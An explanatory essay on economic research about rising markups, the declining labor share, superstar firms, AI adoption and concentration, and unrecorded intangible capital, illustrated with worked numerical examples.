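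Hubmer and Restrepo argue against weaker competition as the explanation by separately estimating markups at listed companies. In manufacturing, markups had about zero total effect on the labor share between 1980 and 2012. In other sectors, sales moved toward firms with high markups, but existing firms' own markups fell slightly. That agrees with what Benkard and colleagues found outside finance, though both studies rely on the accounts of listed companies.

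### Letting labor's productivity change separately

Demirer (2025), in *Production Function Estimation with Factor-Augmenting Technology*, addresses the problem within the markup estimate. Most production studies give each firm a single productivity level that applies equally to all its inputs. Demirer adds a second, *labor-augmenting productivity*, which makes each hour of work count as more labor without improving materials or machines.

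Neither kind of productivity appears in company accounts, but they affect input use differently. Higher general productivity lets a firm use less labor and materials in the same proportion, while higher labor productivity changes the ratio between them. If two firms have the same capital and face the same prices but one uses more materials per worker, Demirer infers that their labor productivity differs. A regression of output on inputs that controls for both productivities gives the combined elasticity of labor and materials. Demirer then divides this total between the two inputs according to the firm's spending on each, because a cost-minimizing firm spends on each flexible input in proportion to its elasticity. The markup is therefore always the same whether it is calculated from labor or from materials.

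For the example firm, the method could give the right answer. Demirer calculates an American company's materials as its operating costs minus labor and depreciation, so the AI subscription would count as a material. The firm now spends 25 on labor and 37 on materials, and their true combined elasticity is 62/80, or 0.775, of which labor's part is 0.3125. The markup is 0.775/0.62, or 1.25. It is unclear whether a regression on real data would find 0.775 for this firm.

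Demirer compared this method with the usual Cobb-Douglas regression, using data on listed US manufacturers from 1961 to 2018 and on factories in Chile, Colombia, India and Turkey. The usual method gave higher average markups in every country, by 6 to 13 points. About half of the gap arose because the usual method overestimated the average elasticity of labor and materials, and the other half because it did not account for large firms having lower elasticities than small ones.

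Demirer estimates that the markup in US manufacturing rose from 1.26 in the 1960s to 1.38 in the 2010s, an increase of 11.7 points. The usual method gives 26.4 points. Demirer's estimate of the increase has a standard error of 9.9 points, so the data are consistent with no rise and also with one nearly as large as the usual estimate. From the low point in the 1980s, the increase is 17.7 points with a standard error of 8.3, which is harder to attribute to chance.

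Demirer also estimates markups with two other specifications. One includes labor-augmenting productivity but uses a more rigid formula for how inputs combine, and it gives a rise of 39.3 points, more than the usual method. The other uses a flexible formula but includes only general productivity, and it gives a rise of 20.6 points. The smaller rise therefore appears only when Demirer allows for both, and accounting for labor productivity does not make the growth in markups disappear. The results also cover only manufacturing, while much of the spending on AI occurs in information and business services.

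### What a change in the mix can mean

Demirer's method attributes any unexplained change in a firm's mix of labor and materials to labor productivity, but other events change the mix too. Suppose the example firm had dismissed the same workers and paid a contractor 10 to do their work with lower-paid staff. Its accounts would show the same 25 for labor and 37 for materials, even though software had replaced no one. A firm could also report these figures if its remaining employees had become much more productive. Demirer proves that the method cannot recover how easily firms substitute materials for labor, although it recovers the elasticities.

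The reason the elasticities changed may not matter much for the markup, which is right if the estimated elasticities are right. But to say how much of a firm's profit came from replacing labor, an economist has to know what happened to the work, which the accounts do not record.

Market power makes the inference harder. Malikov, Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *A System Approach to Structural Identification of Production Functions with Multi-Dimensional Productivity*, also infer labor productivity from the ratio of materials to labor. They can identify the technology fully if firms sell in perfectly competitive markets, but only partly if firms have market power. Demirer's method allows market power but assumes that firms do not differ in demand in ways the data fail to capture. This rules out an unusually strong brand or captive customers, which are among the main reasons to suspect that an AI-intensive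 firm has market power.

The method also assumes that firms take wages as given. If an employer can hold wages down, it hires fewer people and uses more materials per worker, and the method would wrongly count this as a difference in labor productivity.

Labor productivity doesn't always rise either. When Malikov and colleagues applied their method to Chinese leather manufacturers, they found that labor-augmenting productivity varied widely between firms but grew little over the years, and that technical change was neutral overall. A falling wage bill therefore doesn't necessarily reflect labor-saving progress.

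### When the saving comes out of workers' rents

Some workers earn more than they could in another job, because a union bargained for higher pay or the employer pays extra to keep them. Economists call the excess a *rent*. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have a special reason to automate these jobs, because they save the most where pay is furthest above the market wage.

Suppose the workers replaced by the example firm earned 20 in total and could earn 14 elsewhere. The AI costs 10, so the firm saves 10. Only 4 of that is a gain in efficiency, the difference between what the workers could produce in other jobs and what the AI costs. The other 6 was the workers' rent, which now goes to the firm or its customers. If the AI cost 17 instead, the firm would still save 3, even though the economy would be using resources worth 17 to free up labor worth 14. Profit can therefore rise while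 productivity in the wider sense falls.

A firm can earn this kind of profit without power over prices. A mine with rich ore sells at a world price it cannot influence, so its markup on the last tonne is 1. Most of its tonnes cost less to extract than the last one, and the miners' union has won part of that surplus in wages. If the mine replaces the miners with driverless trucks, the owners get the workers' share, while the price and the markup stay the same. In an industry without such a surplus, rivals would automate too, and the rents would go to customers through lower prices.

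Rents can also distort the measured markup. Fernald and colleagues list bargaining among the reasons the wage a firm pays can differ from the labor cost it responds to. If a union bargains over jobs as well as pay, the example firm may choose its workforce as if labor cost 39, what the workers could earn elsewhere, although it pays them 45. Its marginal cost then reflects a total cost of 84, and its true markup is 1.19. Labor's elasticity is 39/84, and dividing it by labor's revenue share of 0.45 gives an estimated markup of only 1.03. If all the rent went to workers whom AI replaced, the true and estimated markups would both be 1.25 after adoption. The estimate would rise by 22 points and the true markup by only 6, so most of the apparent gain in market power would be the workers' loss of bargaining power.

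### Whether a firm can keep the saving without market power

Critics of the technology explanation can accept all of this and still object that a firm keeps what it saves on wages only if its rivals are weak.

Hubmer and Restrepo's models suggest that firms pass most of what they save by automating on to customers. In the first version of their model, a firm whose costs fall by 10 percent cuts its price by 10 percent, so automation lowers labor's share but leaves the margin over cost unchanged. In the second version, firms with higher markups pass on less. They prove in their *Supplemental Appendix to "Capital–Labor Substitution and Firms' Labor Shares"* that this follows if customers become less sensitive to price as a firm gets cheaper relative to its rivals, and if that sensitivity changes in a particular way. With the demand curve they use for manufacturing, a firm with a markup of 1.15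 would pass on about 80 percent of a cost reduction that its rivals did not share, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 would pass on about 75 percent.

On that demand curve, the example firm would cut its price from 100 to about 91 when its costs fell from 90 to 80. Its markup would rise from 1.11 to 1.14, and its profit on its original sales volume would rise from 10 to 11. To keep the price at 100 and earn 20, it would need some further protection from rivals.

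Profit should not be calculated at the original volume, though, because a lower price would raise sales. At a markup of 1.11, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 10 percent, so a firm that charged 91 while its rivals still charged 100 would more than double its sales. Its total profit would be well over 20, more than it could earn by holding its price, and most of the increase would come from customers who used to buy from rivals.

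## The view that sales moved to the most productive firms

When the example firm cut its price from 100 to 91, most of its extra profit came from customers who left its rivals. Some economists think similar shifts in many industries explain much of the rise in margins and the fall in labor's share. In their view, sales moved to firms that already had low costs, high markups and low labor shares, while the typical firm did not gain power over prices.

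### How tougher competition can raise the average markup

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that sales moved to the most productive firms. In their model, labor has the same output elasticity at every firm, but some firms get more output from the same inputs. These firms have lower marginal costs, so they charge less and sell more. They pass only part of their cost advantage on to customers, because customers who already buy a lot at a low price respond less to a further price cut. Their markups are therefore higher and their labor shares lower, since a firm's labor share equals labor's output elasticity divided by the markup.

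If buyers can compare and switch sellers more easily, perhaps because of price-comparison websites or foreign trade, every firm has to lower its markup. The least efficient firms close, and the efficient ones take their customers. In an industry with two firms and a labor elasticity of 0.6, the efficient firm might have a markup of 1.5 and 20 percent of sales, and the ordinary firm a markup of 1.2 and 80 percent of sales. Their labor shares are 40 and 50 percent, and the industry's is 48 percent. Tougher competition then cuts the markups to 1.44 and 1.15 and raises the efficient firm's share of sales to 70 percent. Both firms now pay workers a larger share of income, yet the industry's labor share drops to 45 percent. The average markup rises from 1.26 to 1.35, even though both firms lowered theirs.

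The result depends on how many customers move. If the efficient firm had reached only 30 percent of sales, the industry's labor share would have risen to 49 percent. Autor and colleagues prove that labor's share falls only if productivity is distributed more unequally than in the Pareto distribution economists usually assume. Under a Pareto distribution, the two effects cancel exactly. Nobody can observe the true distribution, so theory alone can't determine whether the labor share rises or falls.

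### Where the labor share fell

To test the argument, Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which covers both private and listed firms every five years. They studied 676 industries in six sectors between 1982 and 2012. Average sales concentration rose in all six sectors. In a typical retail industry, the 20 largest firms gained 2.7 percentage points of market share every five years, compared with 0.9 points in a typical manufacturing industry.

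Labor's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a 10-point larger rise in the top 20 firms' share of industry sales was associated with a fall about 2.3 points larger in payroll's share of value added. The relationship was negative in all six sectors and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in others.

They also split the fall in manufacturing's labor share into four parts. The first is the change at the average surviving firm, counting every firm equally regardless of size. The second, which they call reallocation, is the change in how strongly size is associated with a low labor share among surviving firms. The third and fourth are the contributions of firms that closed and firms that opened.

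| Change in manufacturing's labor share, 1982–2012, in points | Payroll only | Payroll and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Firms that closed | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| Firms that opened | +5.2 | +5.9 |
| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

In the other five sectors, payroll rose as a share of sales at the average surviving firm, while the reallocation of sales between firms pulled the sector's share down. A general weakening of competition should instead have lowered the labor share at most firms.

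The reallocation figure also includes some of the changes within large firms. In a sector of 100 firms, one firm might make half of all sales. If that firm automates and its labor share drops by 20 points, the sector's share drops by 10 points. The unweighted average across firms drops by only 0.2 points, so the method counts the other 9.8 as reallocation, even though no customer has moved. When Autor and colleagues used methods that give large firms more weight, changes within firms mattered more, mainly at the largest ones. The table therefore shows that large firms account for the decline, but automation by those firms, as Hubmer and Restrepo describe, could produce the same numbers.

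### Factories that grew as their labor shares fell

*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2020) uses census records of American factories from 1967 to 2012 to separate shifts in sales between factories from changes within each factory. Among factories that operated throughout the period, labor's share fell from 55 percent in 1982 to 33 percent in 2012. Kehrig and Vincent calculated that the overall share would have fallen by 4 points instead of 22 if the factories had kept their 1982 sizes and only their labor shares had changed, and would have risen by 5 points if the factories had kept their 1982 labor shares and only their sizes had changed.

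The decline in manufacturing's labor share came from factories that grew while their labor shares were falling. Factories that already had low labor shares did not grow faster than the rest. This rules out the simplest superstar explanation, at least for manufacturing, but it is consistent with a milder version in which a firm becomes more productive, gains customers and only then earns a higher markup.

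Price data also count against the milder version of this view. Kehrig and Vincent studied the fifth of factories with the lowest labor shares in each industry. These factories paid about the same wages as others but produced 2.8 times as much value added per worker. The census records both sales and quantities for some narrowly defined products, such as particular chemicals or aluminum sheet, so their prices can be calculated. For these products, the low-labor-share factories charged 21 percent more than others for the same product, and their relative prices had risen 16.8 percent over the five years in which their labor shares dropped. A factory that wins customers through lower costs would normally cut its price, so Kehrig and Vincent credit demand, such as a popular brand or a new product, more than efficiency.

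Their evidence does not rule out that the low-labor-share factories were more efficient. Sales per worker were 69 percent higher at those factories and prices were 21 percent higher, so they also shipped about 40 percent more goods per worker. The higher prices may also reflect better quality that the product categories miss, and the price data cover only about 4 percent of product records, mostly standardized goods. Still, automation alone does not easily explain higher prices, even though firms in Hubmer and Restrepo's model also automate while their sales grow.

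Only 42 percent of the factories that Kehrig and Vincent call "shooting stars" were still in the lowest fifth five years later, though chance alone would give 20 percent. On average, their labor shares fell 18 points relative to other factories over five years and recovered about 15 points over the next five.

### Telling stronger competition from weaker

Joe Bain argued in 1951 that concentrated industries earn more because barriers protect them from new rivals. Harold Demsetz replied in 1973 that efficiency makes firms both larger and more profitable. Under either theory, concentration and profits rise together and labor's share falls, so economists need other evidence to choose between them.

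If leading firms win by having lower costs, prices should not rise as an industry concentrates. Autor and colleagues cite research that finds little systematic link between prices and concentration. They also find that concentrating industries had faster growth in patents per worker and in productivity, as Demsetz's argument implies. But the correlations are small. When concentration is measured by the market share of the top four firms, they are 0.13 for value added per worker and 0.06 for productivity measured against all inputs. Faster productivity growth therefore explains very little of why some industries concentrated and others did not.

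International comparisons are evidence against the version of the weak-competition theory that blames lax merger control in the United States. European authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms, yet concentration rose and labor's share fell in much of Europe too.

The data on firm entry and turnover fit weaker competition better. In a talk, *Market Power and Innovation*, De Ridder (2021) reported that the entry rate, the number of new firms as a percentage of all firms, had fallen from 14 to 8 percent. Autor and colleagues report that 66 percent of the 500 largest listed US companies by sales in 2000 had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 the figure was 82 percent. Large companies are staying in the top 500 for longer, even if individual factories hold a low labor share only briefly.

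### How software can deter rivals without any legal barrier

The number of new firms can fall without anyone keeping them out. In *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, De Ridder (2024) attributes the decline to firms' growing use of intangible inputs such as software, which raise fixed costs and lower marginal costs.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on software that cuts its marginal cost from $80 to $60 a unit, and it sells a million units a year. It prices just under $80, so firms without the software cannot undercut it. Its markup is about 1.33, and it earns a margin of about $20 million, half of which pays for the software. A newcomer that expects to sell 100,000 units a year would save only $2 million in production costs with the same software, so it doesn't build it and cannot compete. The company has neither colluded nor relied on legal protection, and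 its customers pay no more than before.

De Ridder estimated a model with this mechanism on data from French and American firms. In the model, the spread of intangibles raises productivity at first but later slows its growth. One reason is that a company with a better product may still lose to a leader with very low marginal cost, so it has less incentive to develop that product. Markups that begin as a reward for efficiency can thus hold back innovation, even without misconduct that a competition authority could punish.

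### Concentration as AI spreads

Companies that adopt AI also face fixed costs for reorganizing work and training staff. But they can buy the technology itself from suppliers, and it is getting cheaper. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study how this affects competition.

Firms in the model differ in productivity. Each can produce with ordinary labor alone, or pay a fixed cost and replace part of that labor with AI and a smaller number of workers who have AI skills. The largest firms adopt first, for the same reason as in Hubmer and Restrepo's model. AI suppliers make AI from data and energy, and new suppliers enter until profits just cover the cost of entry. As in the superstar model, large firms' customers are less sensitive to price. With the paper's numbers, a firm whose output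 equals the industry benchmark has a markup of 1.16, and one that produces three times as much has a markup of 1.22.

Cheaper AI has two opposite effects on concentration. It lowers costs for firms that already use AI, which are large, and they take customers from everyone else. It also leads smaller firms to adopt AI and take customers from the large firms. While AI is expensive, few firms are close to adopting it, so the first effect is stronger and concentration rises. As the price falls further, more of the new adopters are smaller firms, and concentration falls. The sales share of the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The same rise and fall occurs if the fixed cost of adoption declines instead, and also if firms can improve the AI with their own data, which favors large firms.

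How the average markup changes depends on why AI spreads. If AI itself gets cheaper, adopters' marginal costs fall, and they keep part of the saving as they grow, so the average markup keeps rising. If instead the fixed cost of adoption falls, existing adopters' marginal costs don't change. The average markup rises while the new adopters are large, then falls once small firms with low markups adopt and gain sales.

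Firooz and colleagues compared the model with data on listed companies, measuring AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose by 8 percentage points more in industries where this measure grew one standard deviation faster. From 2019 to 2025 the association was close to zero. Faster AI hiring went with rising markups in both periods, which they take as evidence that cheaper AI drove adoption. That inference is weak because they measure markup growth by the growth in the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold. When the example firm moved work from its own staff to an AI subscription booked as overhead, this ratio rose even though its true markup stayed at 1.11.

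They also conclude that concentration should fall from here, since a Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of US firms use AI, just past the adoption rate at which concentration peaks in the model. This prediction depends on which firms count as adopters. Adopters in the model have paid to change how they produce, while many real adopters have only bought subscriptions. If only firms that have reorganized their work count, adoption could still be well below 15 percent, and concentration would have further to rise. Surveys of executives put AI use at around 70 percent of firms, which would place the economy far beyond the peak.

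In the paper's model, markups keep large, productive firms from selling as much as would be best for society, and a subsidy on AI adopters' revenue leads them to produce more. The subsidy also raises the average markup, and if it is too generous, it draws in so many smaller adopters that productivity falls. The best rate is about 3 percent of revenue, with a benefit equal to a 0.35 percent rise in consumption. If firms can use their own data to improve the AI, the best rate is 4 percent. A tax on adopters' revenue would lower markups but make households worse off.

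These figures depend on what the model leaves out. Households pay for the subsidy through a lump-sum charge that does not discourage work or saving. The model covers a single period with a fixed number of goods-producing firms, so a leader that gains from the subsidy cannot drive rivals out of business or use its profits to keep new ones away.

### Winning on merit and staying for other reasons

Autor and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule out that firms grow by being efficient and then shut rivals out. They doubt that barriers to entry explain the whole rise in concentration, because the industries that became more concentrated were also innovating faster. But the faster innovation could have come before the barriers.

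One of their own tests suggests that the leaders' advantages have become harder to copy. They measured how quickly later patents cite earlier ones, as a sign of how fast knowledge spreads. Where the share of citations arriving within five years fell by 10 points, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. Slower copying may reflect technology that is harder to understand, data that rivals cannot obtain, or deliberate efforts to block imitation, and citation speed cannot distinguish among these causes.

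Suppose the example firm wins most of the market at a price of 91 and its rivals close. Because a newcomer would have to spend heavily on software and on reorganizing its work before making a sale, the firm can then raise its price back to 100 while its cost stays at 80. Its markup is again 1.25, the same as if it had never cut its price. Its customers gained while the price was 91, by an amount that depends on how long its rivals took to close.

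## The view that margins repay investment the accounts leave out

The example firm that outlasted its rivals probably once paid for the same software and reorganization that now deter newcomers, so part of its yearly profit of 20 may repay that spending. Economists who emphasize this explanation think many firms look unusually profitable because their accounts leave out much of their capital.

When a firm buys a machine, its accountants record an asset and deduct the cost over several years. When it pays engineers to develop a product, trains staff or advertises a brand, they usually deduct the whole cost at once and record no asset, even if the benefit lasts for years. The income this spending brings in later has no cost set against it, so it looks like profit. The omission matters more than it used to because US firms have shifted spending from tangible assets toward knowledge and organization,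 as *Measuring Intangible Capital Market Prices* (2018) describes.

### Turning an expense into an asset

Economists correct the accounts by *capitalizing* the spending, which means treating it as investment. They first estimate how much past spending is still useful. If $I$ is the year's investment and $\delta$ the depreciation rate,

$$K_{\text{end of year}} = (1-\delta)\,K_{\text{start of year}} + I.$$

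They then stop deducting the year's investment and deduct the user cost of the stock instead, with $r$ for the required return:

$$\text{adjusted profit} = \text{revenue} - \text{other costs} - (r+\delta)\,K_{\text{start of year}}.$$

Suppose a software company has revenue of 100, research and development (R&D) spending of 20 and other costs of 60, so it reports a profit of 20. If its R&D loses 30 percent of its value each year and the company has spent 20 every year for a long time, its R&D stock has settled at 66.7, where the yearly loss equals the new spending. If investors require a 10 percent return, the user cost is 40 percent of that stock, or 26.7, and adjusted profit is 13.3.

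Now suppose the company's R&D has been growing by 20 percent a year and has just reached 20. Most of the spending is recent, so the company started the year with a stock of only 40. The user cost is 16 and adjusted profit is 24, more than the company reported.

When investment grows at a steady rate $g$, the starting stock is $I/(g+\delta)$, and

$$\text{adjusted profit} - \text{reported profit} = I\,\frac{g-r}{g+\delta}.$$

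So the accounts overstate profit when investment grows more slowly than the required return and understate it when investment grows faster. If the company's R&D grew by exactly 10 percent a year, both figures would be 20.

This rule limits how far unrecorded investment can explain high margins at AI-intensive firms. A company whose unrecorded investment is growing quickly, as AI laboratories' training costs have, should look less profitable than it is. Unrecorded investment can explain a high margin only once its growth has slowed. Reported profit can then go from too low to too high quickly. If the software company's R&D stopped growing and stayed at 20, with revenue and other costs unchanged, its adjusted profit would be 20.8 the next year and 18.6 the year after, while its reported profit stayed at 20.

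*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) applies similar reasoning to productivity. Firms that adopt a technology with many uses, such as computers or AI, also have to redesign their work and retrain their staff. Statisticians count the cost of doing this but not the assets it creates, so they underestimate productivity growth at first and overestimate it later, when the unrecorded assets raise output. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. An adopter's profit margin would follow the same path, and someone who saw only the climb might mistake it for growing market power.

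Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9 percent above its official level at the end of 2017. They infer that investment from companies' stock market valuations. This is a weakness here, because a company that investors value for its captive customers would also appear to own a lot of unrecorded capital.

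### Income that neither labor nor measured capital explains

Missing capital should also show up in national statistics. In *Accounting for Factorless Income*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018) subtracted workers' pay and an estimated user cost for all the capital in the national accounts from the value added by the US private sector. They call the remainder *factorless income* because the calculation assigns it to neither labor nor capital. It has grown as a share of value added since the early 1980s. It could be pure profit, the return on capital that statisticians miss, or a cost of capital that economists underestimate.

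They doubt that it is mostly profit. If it were, profit would have averaged just under 20 percent of business value added between 1960 and 1980, fallen to about zero in the early 1980s and returned to about 15 percent by the 2000s. These swings are almost exactly opposite to those in the real interest rate on Treasury bonds (the rate minus expected inflation), with a correlation of −0.91. That is partly mechanical, since a higher interest rate raises the estimated user cost and leaves less as profit. When they held the real rate at 5 percent, the profit share rose by only a few points after the early 1980s. The same method also produces large swings in housing profits at about the same times, and it is hard to believe that landlords and homeowners gained and lost market power in step with industry.

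Missing capital is a more plausible explanation for recent decades. To account for the remainder since 1970, it would have to make up about 30 percent of all capital, only moderately more than other economists estimate. For the 1960s, it would have to be more than half of all capital and worth about three times a year's output, which Karabarbounis and Neiman find less plausible. They acknowledge that a different way of choosing among possible histories might reduce the 1960s figure. They favor the last explanation, in which firms' required return did not fall as far as Treasury yields did, perhaps because investors wanted more compensation for risk. But they don't have an explanation for why the gap changed over time.

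*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion for nonfinancial corporations. Barkai estimates the required return on capital from the cost of debt and equity, and finds that it fell from 11.3 to 6.3 percent between 1984 and 2014. Firms did not add enough capital to make up for this, so capital costs fell from 32 to 25 percent of value added. Labor's share fell too. Pure profit rose from −5.6 to 7.9 percent of value added, an increase worth about $14,600 per employee in 2014. The starting date makes the increase larger, since Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that profits were unusually low in the 1980s.

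Barkai tested whether missing capital could explain the rise. The national accounts already include software and R&D, so Barkai added existing estimates of what firms spend on advertising, market research, training and organization. This explained only 1 of the 13.5 points. Barkai then tried many hypothetical histories of unrecorded investment, and none explained the whole rise. To explain even half of it, the missing capital had to depreciate by no more than 10 percent a year and be worth at least $22 trillion in 2014, over 50 percent more than all the structures, equipment and intellectual property in the national accounts.

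The depreciation rate matters so much because it determines how large a stock a given amount of spending leaves behind. In this table, the software company always spends 20 on R&D and reports a profit of 20, and only the depreciation rate and its past R&D growth vary.

| Growth of R&D | Adjusted profit, 10% depreciation | 22% depreciation | 30% depreciation | 44% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
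| 0% a year | 0.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| 10% a year | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 20% a year | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 |

If R&D lost only 10 percent of its value a year, a company with constant spending would earn no pure profit. The rates in Barkai's data are 22 percent for intellectual property and 44 percent for training, advertising and organization. At 44 percent, more than three-quarters of the reported profit is pure profit. These rates are uncertain because firms rarely sell half-used research or a partly trained workforce. An AI model that is replaced by a better one within a year or two would probably fall toward the right of the table, where missing investment explains the least of the reported profit.

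Barkai also points out that, whatever the depreciation rate, a fall in the required return applies to unrecorded capital as well. If that capital only kept pace with output, its cost would have taken a shrinking share of firms' income, and including it would make the rise in profit steeper.

### A labor share that fell when the bookkeeping changed

US statisticians began counting software as investment in the national accounts in 1999, and R&D and artistic originals in 2013, and they revised the figures for earlier years as well. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that these changes account for the entire measured decline in the US labor share.

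Suppose the software company's only costs are wages, 60 for ordinary staff and 20 for researchers. If R&D counts as an expense, output is 100 and labor receives 80 percent of it. If R&D counts as an investment, the company has also made an asset worth 20 for its own use, so output is 120 and labor's share is 67 percent, although wages are the same. The gap between the two shares widens as firms devote more of their spending to research and software.

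In a 2018 draft, Koh and colleagues wrote that the result holds "in a purely accounting sense". The result doesn't explain why firms invested so much more in intellectual property, and cheaper software that replaced workers could be one reason. It also depends on counting all the income from the new investment as capital income. Koh and colleagues regard this assumption as arbitrary and extreme, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the Labor Share Declined* (2019). If half of the company's extra 20 counted as labor income, labor's share would be 75 percent.

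The finding makes the falling labor share weaker evidence of market power, but it does less to explain high profits. Pure profit still rises in Barkai's data, which already count software and R&D as investment.

### Splitting a company's value

Much of the disagreement about profit is over the required return, which nobody observes. Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, infer it from what investors pay for companies.

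Suppose a manufacturer that is not growing has physical capital of 100, which loses 5 percent of its value a year, and intangible capital of 50, which loses 30 percent. It earns 42 a year before investment and spends 20 replacing worn-out capital, which leaves 22 for its owners. If investors value the company at 220, they must require a return of 10 percent. The user cost is then 15 for the physical capital and 20 for the intangible capital. The remaining 7 is pure profit, which Crouzet and Eberly call rents. At a 10 percent return, a permanent income of 7 is worth 70, so the company's value of 220 consists of 100 in physical capital, 50 in intangible capital and 70 in rents.

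They also divide the rents between the two kinds of capital in proportion to user cost, which assigns 30 to physical capital and 40 to intangibles. The manufacturer is worth 120 more than its physical capital, and 90 of that consists of intangible assets and the rents they earn. An analyst who treated the intangible spending as an ordinary expense would count the whole 120 as rents.

Crouzet and Eberly find that rents in US nonfinancial corporations rose from 1.5 percent of value added in 1985 to 7.7 percent in 2015, about half the increase Barkai finds. They estimate that the average user cost of capital fell only from 17.1 to 15.2 percent, while Barkai estimates a fall from about 20 to 14 percent. One reason for the smaller fall is that intangibles, which wear out quickly and are costly to maintain, became a larger share of capital. In 2015, intangibles and the rents on them made up 39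 percent of the gap between companies' value and the value of their physical capital.

These figures include little intangible capital other than R&D. For listed companies, Crouzet and Eberly could also include organization capital, such as brands and better ways of running a supply chain, by treating 30 percent of selling, general and administrative expense (SG&A) as investment. This lowered their estimate of rents after 2001 from 8.7 to 4.9 percent of value added. In the consumer sector, mainly retail and wholesale trade, the estimate fell from 12.4 to 2.7 percent.

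This explanation has less support in the high-tech sector, mainly software and information technology. With only R&D included, the sector's rents rose from 4.4 percent of value added in 1985–2000 to 11.0 percent in 2001–2017. Organization capital there hardly grew relative to R&D, so adding it left the increase in rents about the same. Unrecorded investment seems to explain more of the profit at retailers than at the companies most likely to sell AI.

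The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If enthusiasm pushed the manufacturer's value from 220 to 275, the implied required return would fall to 8 percent and the estimated rents would rise from 7 to 10, even though the business had not changed. This error could be large for AI companies, whose value depends heavily on expected growth.

Rents in this sense can also arise when price equals marginal cost. A firm with returns to scale of 0.95 that sells at marginal cost has a profit of 5 percent of revenue, by the identity $\nu/\mu = 1-\pi$. Crouzet and Eberly find that returns to scale of about that size would account for most of the rents they measure, but their data cannot separate returns to scale from markups.

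### What overhead is

Uncertainty about which costs are investment also affects estimates of the markup. De Loecker and colleagues calculated theirs from cost of goods sold (COGS) and left out SG&A. James Traina's *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) recalculated the markup for listed companies using both. Fernald and colleagues, a team that includes Traina, report that the average markup rose from 1.19 to 1.45 between 1950 and 2016 with COGS alone, and from 1.15 to 1.17 with SG&A added.

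Karabarbounis and Neiman got a similar result when they reran the method. Across 13 countries, the ratio of sales to COGS rose by an average of 0.041 a decade, while the ratio of sales to COGS plus SG&A rose by 0.002. Companies had moved costs from COGS to SG&A, and total operating costs had changed much less relative to sales.

De Loecker and colleagues reply that SG&A is largely a fixed cost, so it doesn't belong in marginal cost. They also argue that company accounts divide costs better than census data, because US accounting rules make companies separate production costs from overhead, while census data lump production and overhead workers together. Their markup still rose steeply when they counted overhead as a separate input rather than combining it with COGS, as Traina did.

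But the accounting split between COGS and SG&A does not match the economic split between variable and fixed costs very well. SG&A includes sales commissions and delivery costs, which rise with sales, as well as marketing and R&D. Companies also have some freedom in how they classify costs. Traina found that SG&A within a firm tends to change smoothly, as routine expenses do, whereas fixed costs would more often change in jumps. Even if all SG&A were fixed, leaving a productive input out of the regression would tend to inflate the estimated elasticity of COGS, and the error would grow as SG&A became a larger share of costs.

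Consider a company with revenue of 100, COGS of 70 and SG&A of 20. For simplicity, suppose the output elasticity is one in each case.

| Treatment of SG&A | Estimated markup | Profit before the cost of recorded capital |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is a fixed cost | 1.43 | 10 |
| All of it varies with sales | 1.11 | 10 |
| 14 varies with sales, 6 is investment | 1.19 | 8 |

The last row assumes that the company has invested 6 every year and that the asset depreciates by 30 percent a year, which gives a user cost of 8. The treatment of SG&A changes the markup a great deal but profit very little. Traina's result is therefore stronger evidence against a large rise in markups than against a rise in profits. According to Karabarbounis and Neiman, sales rose from 1.14 times operating costs in 1980 to 1.22 times in 2014, which means the operating margin rose from about 12 to 18 percent of sales. The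 ratio had already been 1.20 in 1953, however.

### When the missing asset keeps rivals out

Accountants do record the intangible assets a company acquires by buying another company. The software company with constant R&D pays its owners 20 a year, so at a 10 percent return it is worth 200. Its R&D stock accounts for 66.7 of that, and the other 133.3 is the value of its future pure profit of 13.3 a year. If a larger company buys it for 200, the buyer's accountants record the technology and brands they can identify and enter the rest of the price as *goodwill*. An economist who then counts the whole price as capital will charge a 10 percent return on the extra 133.3, or 13.3 a year. Measured pure profit falls to zero, though customers pay the same prices as before.

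Economists can avoid this by valuing the assets at what it would cost to rebuild them. But ignoring the purchase price can also be a mistake, because part of it may pay for a trained team or a working organization whose costs the seller had expensed.

Capitalizing one company's spending can also leave out what other companies spent on failed attempts. Suppose ten companies each spend 20 trying to develop a product, and only one succeeds. For investors in the ten together to earn 10 percent after a year, the winner has to bring in 220. Its own books show an investment of 20 and a profit of 200. *The Intangible Gap* (Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the training of language models among the investments whose outcomes are highly skewed in this way, so the return of a single successful AI company is a poor guide to what investors in the field have earned.

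An unrecorded asset can also be a source of market power. The software company's 66.7 might consist largely of data about how its customers work. A rival with no customers could not collect such data, even with the same 66.7 to spend. Crouzet and Eberly's results suggest that similar cases may be common. Within manufacturing, health care and high tech, the industries where intangibles grew most also tended to have the largest increases in rents. Crouzet and Eberly suggest that intangibles in these sectors may set a firm's products apart and let it charge more. In consumer businesses and services the link was weak or absent, perhaps because intangibles there mostly cut costs and intensify price competition.

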